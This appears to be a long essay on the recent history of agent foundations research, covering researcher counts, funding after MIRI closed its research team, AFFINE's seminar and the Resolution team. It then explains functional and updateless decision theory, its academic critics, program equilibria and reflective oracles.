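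McAleese classified four organizations as agent foundations. He listed MIRI with 10 FTEs and recorded its research as closed in 2024. The other three were still active: Dovetail with 5 FTEs, CORAL (Kosoy's group) with 2, and Orthogonal with 1. Without MIRI, the total fell from 18 FTEs to 8. His table shows 522 FTEs in technical AI safety as a whole at the end of 2023, and the share in agent foundations fell from 3.4 percent to 1.3 percent.

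McAleese's figures almost certainly exaggerate the fall in the number of researchers. His 10 FTEs for MIRI is twice the number of people in MIRI's own list. The list was incomplete, but nothing in MIRI's hiring record suggests that it left out half of the team. His method mostly counts people at organizations, with separate rows for a few other individuals, so Garrabrant and Demski dropped out of the total when they became independent. Eisenstat and Fallenstein dropped out too, because McAleese treated MIRI after 2024 purely as an advocacy organization. He gave it 5 FTEs, which looks too low given that its staff page listed 26 people the following spring.

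Counting researchers by name puts five people at MIRI instead of 10, which gives agent foundations 13 FTEs out of 517 at the end of 2023, or 2.5 percent. For 2025, adding Eisenstat and Fallenstein at MIRI and counting Garrabrant and Demski as full-time independents gives 12 FTEs out of 608, or 2 percent. On this count, MIRI lost most of its team, but the field lost only one researcher, Benson-Tilsen, who may have continued the work elsewhere.

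These figures are still rough because McAleese assumed that every organization had always been its present size. His model gives MIRI 10 FTEs from 2000, when it consisted only of Yudkowsky, and gives Dovetail 5 FTEs in 2023. The 2024 shallow review, after Altair's correction, listed only 2 people at Dovetail. If Dovetail grew from 2 to 5, the number of agent foundations researchers outside MIRI rose while MIRI's number was falling.

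The count depends at least as much on how agent foundations is defined. McAleese listed the group led by Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory for AI systems, under "multi-agent alignment" with 8 FTEs. Some of the questions that grew out of MIRI's agenda concern games between programs, so someone could reasonably count Conitzer's group as agent foundations. That alone would double McAleese's 2025 figure from 8 to 16.

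Critics of McAleese's count mostly thought his total for the field was too low. One objected that he was counting people at AI safety organizations and missed academics who study safety without using that label. McAleese agreed. Another commenter noticed that he had revised his figures for past years upward, and suggested he might be undercounting the present field by 50 to 100 percent. If so, agent foundations is an even smaller part of alignment research than these percentages imply, unless he missed its researchers at the same rate.

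Most of the long-term decline in share would have happened even if MIRI had kept the team. In 2022 McAleese estimated that about 300 FTEs worked in technical AI safety, and in 2025 he estimated about 600. Part of that increase comes from a longer list of organizations, but he also estimated growth of 21 percent a year, close to Arb Research's figure of about 20 percent. At that rate the field doubles in under four years, which halves the share of a team that stays at five people. One commenter who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI. Five people would have been at least a sixth of that group.

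The estimate of 12 FTEs for 2025 also depends on somebody paying Garrabrant and Demski. Without them, the estimate is 10, almost a quarter fewer than at the end of 2023. In August 2024, Demski had not yet secured any funding.

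## Money and new employers, 2024 to 2026

Demski wrote in his August 2024 post that, for his sanity, he would mostly stop worrying about money and return to research. He did open an account on Patreon, where supporters pledge a monthly sum. He did not expect it to become his main income but would have liked it to, because he preferred taking money from many people who valued his work to regularly justifying that work in grant applications.

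The highest level of support Demski offered was at first $50 a month, and one commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at that level to make a salary. Another suggested adding a level of $10,000 a month, which they thought would pay for one full-time alignment researcher. Raising that much would take 200 people giving $50 each. When Demski added a level of $500 a month, someone promptly signed up, but this came to only $6,000 a year.

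A third commenter advised Demski to try Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, so that American donors could deduct their gifts from their taxes. He later had a project there. In his *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he described how he had used his funding in 2025. That spring he led a project at AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work under an experienced researcher. The project was about trust between agents, and two of his four mentees, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became coauthors of a paper he had drafted the year before. The group kept meeting weekly after the camp ended.

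By 2025 Demski had found some funding and had begun to train people outside MIRI and work with them openly. In 2024 he had argued, against some of his colleagues, that secrecy slows research because outsiders can't respond to it. He now had a second reason to publish, because donors who had never worked with him could judge only what they could read.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants

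Supporters of the former MIRI researchers set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) to apply for grants on their behalf, and hoped it might become their new institutional home. But one of the people involved wrote that AFFINE had received only "relatively small amounts" from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, that the researchers still had no new home, and that they would probably have to keep applying for grants separately.

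The fund advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who pays for the grants. Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that Tallinn created it largely so that he could truthfully tell people that his donations were out of his hands and lobbying him was pointless. Evaluators called "recommenders" make most of the judgments. For each applicant, a recommender specifies how valuable another dollar would be as the grant grows. Tallinn specifies in a similar way how much he values deferring to each recommender. Software uses both sets of figures to simulate many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn can still adjust the result.

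Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes three groups of recommenders, called tracks: six people on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. Applicants could flag their application for either of the two smaller tracks, but anyone whose request for an advance grant had succeeded was eligible for money from all three. The fund also added an artificial recommender that averaged the views of all twelve people. An applicant's total is the sum of what the three tracks and this average recommended. These are the four entries closest to MIRI's former research:

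| Entry | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $0 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| AFFINE, "Technical Research" | $43,000 | $97,000 | $0 | $25,000 | $165,000 |
| CORAL (Kosoy's group) | $47,000 | $71,000 | $0 | $22,000 | $140,000 |
| AFFINE, "Algorithm Design" | $0 | $64,000 | $0 | $15,000 | $79,000 |

Both AFFINE grants went to Ashgro, a charity that receives money for many small projects, so the recipient's name does not show who did the research. Mowshowitz, who was one of the recommenders on the Freedom Track, identifies the $79,000 entry, "AFFINE Algorithm Design", as Johannes Mayer, who does agent foundations work and wanted to hire help. Mayer is not on MIRI's lists of its former team, so this money kept the research going without paying anyone MIRI had let go.

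The $165,000 listed as "Technical Research" probably paid Demski. *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE, which fits the label. This evidence is indirect, though, and AFFINE had applied on behalf of several people. Garrabrant has no entry of his own in the 2025 list. He may have received part of the $165,000 or relied on other income.

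Eisenstat received much more funding than his former colleagues. His $593,000, which the fund split evenly between Ashgro and MIRI, was more than three and a half times what AFFINE received for technical research. Mowshowitz describes the program as Eisenstat and one other person, whom he does not name, doing research at MIRI. Fallenstein is an obvious candidate, since she is the only other member of the old team who stayed on MIRI's staff page, but it may have been a new hire.

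Donors had given money specifically for Eisenstat's research, and MIRI was receiving about $296,500 of it for him, which helps to explain why MIRI still listed him in May 2026. MIRI had turned down a similar arrangement for the whole team in 2024, perhaps because it found one or two people easier to host than a group without a leader. Still, the grant shows that MIRI could administer outside money for research it no longer wanted to fund, which is what its critics had asked it to do.

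MIRI's chief executive, Bourgon, and its president, Soares, were two of the six recommenders on the Main Track. Within about a year of ending the team, they were advising the fund that its former members applied to. The announcement breaks the sums down only by track, so it does not show how either man rated these applications. MIRI received a recommendation of $1,607,000, nearly all from the Freedom Track, but $1,392,000 of that depended on MIRI raising the same amount from other donors. The full recommendation was about twice the $758,000 for Eisenstat and AFFINE's technical research combined.

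The four entries in the table add up to $977,000, or 2.8 percent of the $34.33 million that the fund recommended that year. The total depends on which research counts as part of the field. The fund also recommended $258,000 and $230,000 for John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study how minds form concepts. Including them raises the share to 4.3 percent.

The three people on the Freedom Track recommended more money for the four entries than the six on the Main Track did. Mowshowitz was sympathetic to agent foundations. He expected AGI to be based on large language models, but thought people would have a better chance of controlling a system with a different design, and that agent foundations might lead to one. He also argued that decision theory could help people through the period when AI becomes very powerful. Because very few people work on these problems, he thought they were worth a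 try even if the most likely result was too little progress to matter.

His main worry was that researchers might be doing decision theory "into the void", with nobody reading their papers or acting differently because of them. He also warned that he had no time to investigate most applications seriously. The fund's method is designed to favor projects that excite at least one recommender. That suits agent foundations, which few outsiders can assess, but the same researchers could get much less money if the recommenders change. Mowshowitz wrote that Eisenstat was funded for now but had "only limited runway".

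### AFFINE's seminar

In 2026 AFFINE turned to training new researchers and held a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic. Most of the thirty participants had some background in science or mathematics. The mentors included Demski, Hänni, Kosoy and Mayer, some for only part of the month.

AFFINE objected to the way the field usually trains people. Most programs expect a result within a few months, and the only reliable way to produce one is to work within somebody else's framing of the problem. Funders reward this because they can see what they are paying for. AFFINE's organizers believe that nobody has yet stated the central problems of alignment well, so they asked participants not to work on anything they could make significant progress on in a month.

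The participants did not believe the organizers at first. They assumed the organizers were secretly judging their output and tried to work out what would count. Eventually the organizers explained what they wanted. They held talks and workshops four days a week and let participants run their own sessions on two more. Good mentors were scarce, so the organizers also built an app where participants could offer to explain topics to each other, and most of the teaching happened that way.

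A month later, participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. They were still in touch with about seven people they had met there. These are good ratings, but the participants had chosen to spend a month at the seminar and were rating their own progress. The seminar also discouraged quick results, which makes it unusually hard to evaluate. A better test will be whether some of the thirty are still working on these questions in several years, and whether anyone pays them to. Some did not want to become researchers and were heading for governance or public communication. The organizers first regarded this as a flaw and later as an advantage.

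AFFINE had little money of its own. It asked on Manifund for enough to pay its creator, Mateusz Bagiński, and two colleagues the minimum wage for two months while they prepared the next seminar, planned for January 2027. They also wanted to start a longer fellowship and eventually build a hub that would create and support several research organizations.

### Money from the British government

Kosoy, an outside research associate, also lost her MIRI funding. Mowshowitz writes that Kosoy's research agenda had to continue without MIRI's support after MIRI changed course. She got new funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research.

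ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 small projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each, including Kosoy's agenda at CORAL and Altair's group, Dovetail. ARIA doesn't state what each project received, but the £500,000 limit is several times the $140,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for CORAL, so ARIA may well be Kosoy's larger supporter. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a separate project, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", which Kosoy leads at ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit.

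ARIA wants mathematical proofs that an AI system will behave as intended. Kosoy's agenda fits well because it aims at such guarantees. Garrabrant's or Demski's work would be harder to describe in those terms, since much of it is an attempt to find out which concepts a proof should use. This government program can therefore support one of MIRI's old research lines but has no obvious place for the others.

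The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, started a larger program, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards from the program, which had £27 million from governments, companies and charities, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. DSIT, the responsible ministry, published the press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* on February 19, 2026. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and chose 60.

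The institute described three of the winning projects in detail. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead the one closest to agent foundations. They study how to design rules and control information so that an AI system has reason to behave well, including by deciding what it remembers and forgets. This overlaps with MIRI's old interest in how agents deal with each other, but it starts from established economics, and the money goes to people with secure academic careers.

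Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Even the smallest would have been a lot of money for an independent theorist, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the institute is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026. By then, several of the people who had run the grant program were leaving to start an organization that would hire theorists directly.

### Resolution

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, founded Resolution with two colleagues from its alignment team and four people from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks. One of the four was Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to lead Timaeus's research. They originally called the organization Sequent. A profile of Resolution on the job site Built In Charlotte dates the founding to May 2026.

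Resolution's founders think that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that the big AI companies are not on course to know beforehand whether it will be safe. In its launch announcement, Resolution argues that the companies' methods work in the situations where people test them, but nobody can explain when they will fail elsewhere. The founders want principled reasons to expect good behavior to carry over to new situations, which Soares and Fallenstein had also asked for in 2014.

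Resolution's plan for getting there is very different from MIRI's. The founders want to pursue many approaches at once, each of which may fail, and to have AI systems do as much of the research as possible. They want to use both theory and experiments to catch mistakes, because a false result that passes one check may still fail the other. They aim to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, mostly in Berkeley, with others in London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

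The founders gave several reasons for putting everyone in one organization. Researchers in different areas could fill gaps in each other's work much faster than if their groups compared notes every six months. AI companies might refuse to share their newest models with small nonprofits that can't protect them. The founders also thought a single large organization could raise money more easily than several small ones, and they were soon proved right.

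Their first goal was $100 million to $150 million. Resolution then announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder, and it confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

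The same grantmaker had supplied more than two thirds of MIRI's listed support in 2020. It still supported theoretical work on alignment, but now as part of a plan built around automation and experienced leaders from government and industry, neither of which a few theorists looking for salaries in 2024 could offer.

The base grant would cover about 19 years of MIRI's spending at the 2024 rate, and the full $160 million is more than 160 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all four entries in the table above. But the grant is for the whole organization, and neither Resolution nor Gillen has stated the agent foundations team's budget. Five researchers would be an eighth of a staff of 40 and a sixteenth of a staff of 80. Their share of the money could be smaller, because Resolution must also pay for computing and the engineers who automate research, or larger if they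 end up using AI systems heavily. The grant also includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution plans to spend on alignment research elsewhere and on services that the whole field uses.

### The new team

Resolution's launch announcement had already named agent foundations among the areas that interested its founders, along with other work on game theory. A handful of research directors would each choose a direction and hire their own people, and the areas Resolution covered would depend on who joined. This suited a group that already had its own research questions and wanted to keep working on them.

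When Gillen announced that he, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Hänni were joining, he described their work as a continuation of the MIRI team's. Their first three projects were on concepts, on trust and legitimacy, and on better foundations for game theory. He also promised plenty of exploration beyond these. Gillen wants curiosity, as well as fear of extinction, to motivate the research, because he thinks people without curiosity easily drift away from the deepest confusions toward something more manageable.

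Garrabrant and Demski spent 22 to 27 months without a common employer after leaving MIRI, since Resolution did not exist until about May 2026 and Gillen had announced the team by early October. Some of the old team had money in the meantime, as Demski had funding in 2025 and Eisenstat was still at MIRI, but they had to rely on separate grants.

Unlike MIRI, Resolution pays well above the usual rates for nonprofits and universities, and it plans to publish openly by default after checking whether a result could help someone build more dangerous AI. This policy is close to what Demski wanted.

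The founders said at the launch that they did not currently plan to hire people who still needed a lot of mentoring, and admitted that this could hurt young researchers. But Gillen plans to take on interns and junior researchers later. If he can, some of AFFINE's participants may find work on his team.

The team joined partly to find out whether AI could speed up its research. Demski had been interested in this since at least 2024, and AFFINE quotes him saying that Anthropic's AI model Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him. Gillen is more doubtful and writes only that the idea is worth trying.

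There is good reason to doubt how much AI can help, especially in this field. AFFINE's organizers expect AI to improve fastest at well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check, and agent foundations has few of those. They also point out that people find it hard to judge intellectual work they could not have done themselves. Resolution's founders concede much of this, writing that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that today's models have much less of the necessary judgment than the best researchers. An AI system that proves theorems quickly would still help Demski and Garrabrant, but they would have to decide which theorems were worth proving.

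Gillen also had a more serious worry about his new employer, which was that research on automating alignment work might make AI systems more capable in general and so leave less time to make them safe. His best guess is that Resolution will only make good use of models' existing abilities and will avoid research that could make models more capable in general. He says that by joining, the team is not endorsing everything else Resolution does, morally or technically, and that he expects disagreements over priorities. Resolution plans to publish some of its discussions on the subject.

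Gillen thinks that agent foundations, like most work on AI safety, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it. MIRI's leaders used the same reasoning when they stopped funding the research and moved their money into advocacy. But Gillen concludes that somebody should still keep "chipping away" at the knowledge that alignment will require, which makes sense if there is a fair chance of a long delay. Resolution's founders are instead betting that little time is left and that AI will have to do much of the work. They also hope to apply some ideas from agent foundations to existing language models, long before anyone completes the theory. Gillen's announcement doesn't promise this, and the two sides may well disagree about it if the founders want results within two or three years.

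## Decision theory and games between programs

Resolution's new team has a project on better foundations for game theory, which returns to a question Yudkowsky was writing about at MIRI by 2010: how should an agent choose when others can predict it? People seldom face this question in a pure form because they can only guess at each other's thoughts, but anyone with a copy of a computer program can run it in advance and see what it does.

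### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already filled the boxes and left. She put the million in box B only if she expected the agent to take only box B.

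Evidential decision theorists ask how good it would be to learn that they had taken each action. An agent who takes only box B will find it full with 99 percent probability, so she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both boxes, box B is full with only 1 percent probability and she expects just 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes only box B.

Causal decision theorists consider only what an action causes. The agent can't change what is in box B, so she gives it the same probability p of being full whatever she does. Taking only box B is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so she takes both. The predictor can follow this argument too, so the agent usually finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000.

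Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). An agent who follows FDT treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. If two calculators both add 6288 and 1048, they show the same number because they compute the same sum, although neither affects the other. Similarly, the predictor's model of the agent computes the same decision as she does, so when she imagines her function returning "one box", she also imagines the predictor expecting one box. She calculates the same expected payoffs as the evidential theorist, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and takes one box.

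The formulas differ only in how the agent imagines the alternatives. V is the value of the outcome, and E is the expected value. The expression do(X = x), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting X to x and updating only the things that depend on X.

- Evidential decision theory: choose the action a with the highest E(V | action = a).
- Causal decision theory: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(action = a)).
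- Functional decision theory: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(output of my decision function = a)).

FDT and evidential decision theory agree on Newcomb's problem but disagree on the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and gives 99 percent of them cancer. Only 1 percent of people without the lesion get cancer. On the standard formulation, an evidential theorist refuses to smoke, because smoking would be bad news about her health. A causal theorist smokes, since refusing can't remove the lesion. A functional theorist smokes too, because the lesion causes cancer without modeling anyone's decisions.

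FDT differs from both older theories in the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a ride to town if the hitchhiker promises to pay her $1,000 there. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Causal and evidential theorists would see nothing to gain by paying once they reached town. They already know this in the desert, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. A functional theorist would pay, so they can promise honestly and usually get the ride.

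| Problem | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Don't smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in town | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

### Choosing a policy in advance

Wei Dai had published a related idea on LessWrong in 2009, which became updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent using UDT picks the policy with the highest expected value according to its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to everything the agent might observe, and the agent follows the policy it picked whatever it sees.

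Suppose the hitchhiker considers dying as bad as losing $1,000,000. If her policy is to pay, she loses $1,000 in 99 percent of cases and her life in the 1 percent where the driver wrongly thinks she is lying, for an expected loss of $10,990. If her policy is not to pay, the driver catches the lie 99 percent of the time, and her expected loss is $990,000. She therefore pays, even though she is already safe when she does it.

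An agent can use the same reasoning to decide when to resist blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer who demands $1,000 to stop the release of information that would cost the victim $1,000,000. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the victim will pay, so someone who refuses to pay loses money only when she predicts wrongly. If that happens 0.09 percent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 cost of always paying. Above 0.1 percent, paying is better.

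Yudkowsky and Soares note that their preferred version of FDT also chooses policies. Demski later explained that FDT was partly an umbrella term for MIRI's approach and that UDT illustrates it more concretely. UDT has a clear standard of success, at least for a single agent in a fully specified game, because the best policy is the one with the highest expected value under the prior.

### The dispute with academic philosophers

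A philosophy journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Wolfgang Schwarz, one of the referees, had recommended major revisions, and he explained his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thought their paper made a significant point but was unclear and neglected closely related work, such as David Gauthier's on rational dispositions.

He also thought that some of the theory's advice was "insane". Suppose a blackmailer demands one dollar to keep a secret that would ruin you, and you are certain that nobody will ever blackmail you again. Schwarz would pay, but a functional decision theorist may refuse, because blackmailers are less likely to threaten people who refuse. Schwarz replied that the blackmailer has already made this threat. He conceded that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

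Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that functional theorists end up richer. Schwarz answered that this depends on whom one compares. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better. Functional theorists do better only if one also counts everyone who was never threatened because they would have refused. One commenter defended this wider comparison, arguing that a perfect predictor would never threaten a functional theorist and a nearly perfect one would only rarely. Schwarz accepted that selfish functional theorists often do better on average across a population. He preferred to compare theories over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents got into them, but admitted that he couldn't prove his test was better.

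He gives an example in which the wider comparison doesn't clearly help. You are deciding whether to have children, which would make your life miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. If you follow FDT, you therefore have children and are miserable, whereas a causal theorist would have a much better life. The commenter replied that FDT still makes your existence more likely. That is true if your father used the theory, but your own choice can't bring about your existence in any ordinary sense, and this is what the two sides disagree about.

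Schwarz also suggested that some of the same benefits could be had more simply by building a causal decision theorist who cares about different things. An agent with a strong sense of pride will refuse to give in to blackmail, and one who cares about her twin will cooperate with her. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation almost never arises. He is probably right about humans, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face it often, because other programs and the systems' own programmers will act on predictions of what the systems do.

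William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, tried to show that the theory fails even when the agent is certain of the outcome. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box. You are alone in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, even though you can see the bomb in it.

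In a reply to MacAskill, Demski judged the choice as it stood before the predictor acted. Someone whose policy is to go left almost certainly finds no bomb and saves $100. Even if she valued her life at a trillion dollars, the risk would cost her only a trillionth of a dollar on average. Demski compared MacAskill's objection to that of a gambler who loses a bet made at excellent odds and then complains that the bet was irrational.

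Another commenter thought that a version of MacAskill's example did succeed, at least for humans. If the simulated person also sees a bomb, the real person can't tell whether she is the simulation. A selfish person might reason that her choice makes no difference to her if she is a simulation, but that going left kills her if she is real, so she should go right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because a UDT agent ranks whole histories of the world without singling out one of its copies as "me". The commenter saw this as a problem for human decision theory but not for designing AI systems, which don't need such preferences.

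MacAskill and Demski disagree more about which acts to call rational than about design. MacAskill accepts that it's best to be a person who cooperates, even if cooperating is the wrong act in a particular case. But he argues that the best decision procedure to program into an AI system will depend on its computing power and surroundings, and will be much messier than any of these theories. This is a serious objection to treating FDT as a blueprint, and Yudkowsky and Soares did not answer it by choosing examples in which FDT wins.

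### What if the algorithm returned something else?

Functional decision theory requires an agent to consider what would happen if her decision function returned a different output. Schwarz and MacAskill's most damaging objection concerns this step, which nobody has defined. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so if the function returns "one box", supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336.

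In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. Schwarz points out that by this rule, if FDT recommended two boxes, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The agent therefore needs a rule for which mathematical facts to change when it supposes a different output, and which to keep. Schwarz doubts that the resulting beliefs would still obey the laws of probability. He also asks whether supposing a different output in one problem would change the function's output in other problems. If it would, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

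MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about which things compute the same function. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and the reverse. The machine computes what ours does if its minus sign means "positive", but gives the negative of each answer if the sign means "negative". MacAskill thinks the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary, so it is also arbitrary whether a predictor is running your algorithm. And many predictors aren't running anything like it. Someone could predict better than chance simply by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. MacAskill says FDT is a "promissory note" until somebody explains which predictions depend on the agent's decision.

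Yudkowsky and Soares had already called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Their formula works only if somebody supplies a graph showing how every relevant fact depends on the decision function's output. Pearl showed how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent method for logical dependence.

Demski conceded that the difficulty would be damning if another theory could avoid it, but he doubted that any could. A program that can prove things about its own actions has trouble with evidential reasoning too, as the example of an agent choosing between five and ten dollars shows. Demski pointed to simplified models, based on provability logic, in which alternative outputs are well defined. He also hoped that logical induction would help, but so far it had produced only something closer to evidential decision theory.

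This reply gives a reason to study the problem but doesn't supply the missing definition. Critics also reject the claim that everyone shares the difficulty. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026), an Effective Altruism Forum essay, argues that causal theorists never have to suppose anything impossible. They hold fixed whatever their act doesn't cause, but they need not hold fixed initial conditions that would have made the act impossible.

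Schwarz suggested that the agent could avoid the problem by supposing that she is the kind of agent who picks a certain action. She can suppose this because such agents can exist. Game theorists who study programs do something similar when they compare the programs a player could submit.

### Programs that simulate each other

Tennenholtz described program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program that receives the source code of the other players' programs and outputs an action. The programs are in equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own program.

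In the prisoner's dilemma, a player might submit CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate even if they play only once. But if two people independently write slightly different versions, their programs defect on each other.

Bárász, whom MIRI later recruited, and several colleagues published a more robust approach in 2014. Roughly, their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem, which causes trouble for the agent with the five- and ten-dollar bills, helps here because it implies that two FairBots will find such proofs and therefore cooperate. But it may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent such as a large neural network.

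*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), from Carnegie Mellon University, studies programs that run their opponents instead of proving things about them. It builds on εGroundedFairBot, a program Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019. εGroundedFairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated opponent's action.

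Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gives the other player $1,000,000 and defecting gives the defector $1,000. Ann and Bob both submit this program, and ε is 0.1.

1. Ann's program cooperates immediately with probability 0.1. Otherwise it simulates Bob's.
2. The simulated copy of Bob's program also cooperates immediately with probability 0.1. Otherwise it simulates Ann's, and so on.
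3. The chance of reaching an nth simulation is 0.9^n, so the chain is certain to end eventually. It takes nine simulations on average.
4. The last program in the chain cooperates. The program that simulated it copies this, and so does every program back up to Ann's. Bob's program cooperates for the same reason.

Bob can't gain by submitting a different program. If his new program cooperates with probability q, Ann's cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9q. Bob then expects $1,000,000 × (0.1 + 0.9q) + $1,000 × (1 − q), which equals $101,000 + $899,000q. This is $101,000 if his program always defects and $1,000,000 if it always cooperates. How he writes the code doesn't matter, because Ann's program responds only to what his program does.

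The method fails with three players. A program that simulates both opponents starts an average of 2 − 2ε new simulations each time it runs, so the simulations multiply whenever ε is below one half. The program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which this doesn't work. The first player has to punish whichever of the other two defects. If she simulates the second player and sees a defection, she can't tell whether that player defected first or was responding to the third.

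They solved this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, giving them the list with numbers removed from the start. The simulated programs therefore have lower counts, and no chain of simulations can be longer than the original count. The program can then look at several earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game and see who defected first.

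With this shared list, Cooper and colleagues proved that the programs can support any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than the others could hold them down to. Tennenholtz had proved a similar result for programs that compare source code, but those programs are much more fragile. Without a shared list, the new programs still support more outcomes than Oesterheld's original did, but Cooper and colleagues proved that no simulation-based program can match Tennenholtz's full result. They left open exactly which outcomes are possible in that case.

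These are exact theorems about a question MIRI cared about, but they leave out its hardest part, which is supposing that a fixed program returned something different. Bob never has to do this because he compares programs from outside the game. The theorems also don't establish which equilibrium he should aim for. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium too, and if Ann has submitted one, Bob can't do better than defect.

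The Carnegie Mellon group has also worked on the decision theory behind these games. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published an argument in 2021 that causal decision theory gives bad advice in some sequences of choices, and Schwarz discussed it. In 2023 the two of them and Demski, who was then still at MIRI, published *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, which comes closer to MIRI's concerns. It describes agents that can't carry out every relevant calculation and instead learn from experience which hypotheses lead to the rewards they predict. Oesterheld and other colleagues also wrote questions about Newcomb-like problems for language models, and reported in 2024 that more capable models tended to favor evidential decision theory. The models' answers may not match how they would act.

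### Reflective oracles

Programs that predict each other by simulation need a stopping rule, because they never finish if each simulates the other in full. In 2015, Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano addressed this problem differently, by defining a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program is likely to output, even if that program can consult the same device.

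The oracle can avoid contradictions by randomizing its answers. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the definition allows either answer in that case. Fallenstein and her colleagues proved that an oracle exists that does this consistently for all programs at once.

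With such an oracle, researchers could address an old problem in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule learn to predict each other in a repeated game if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability to what the others are really doing. This is hard to guarantee when the others are equally sophisticated. The best strategy against a broad class of opponents is usually too complex to belong to that class, so two such players give each other's strategies zero probability.

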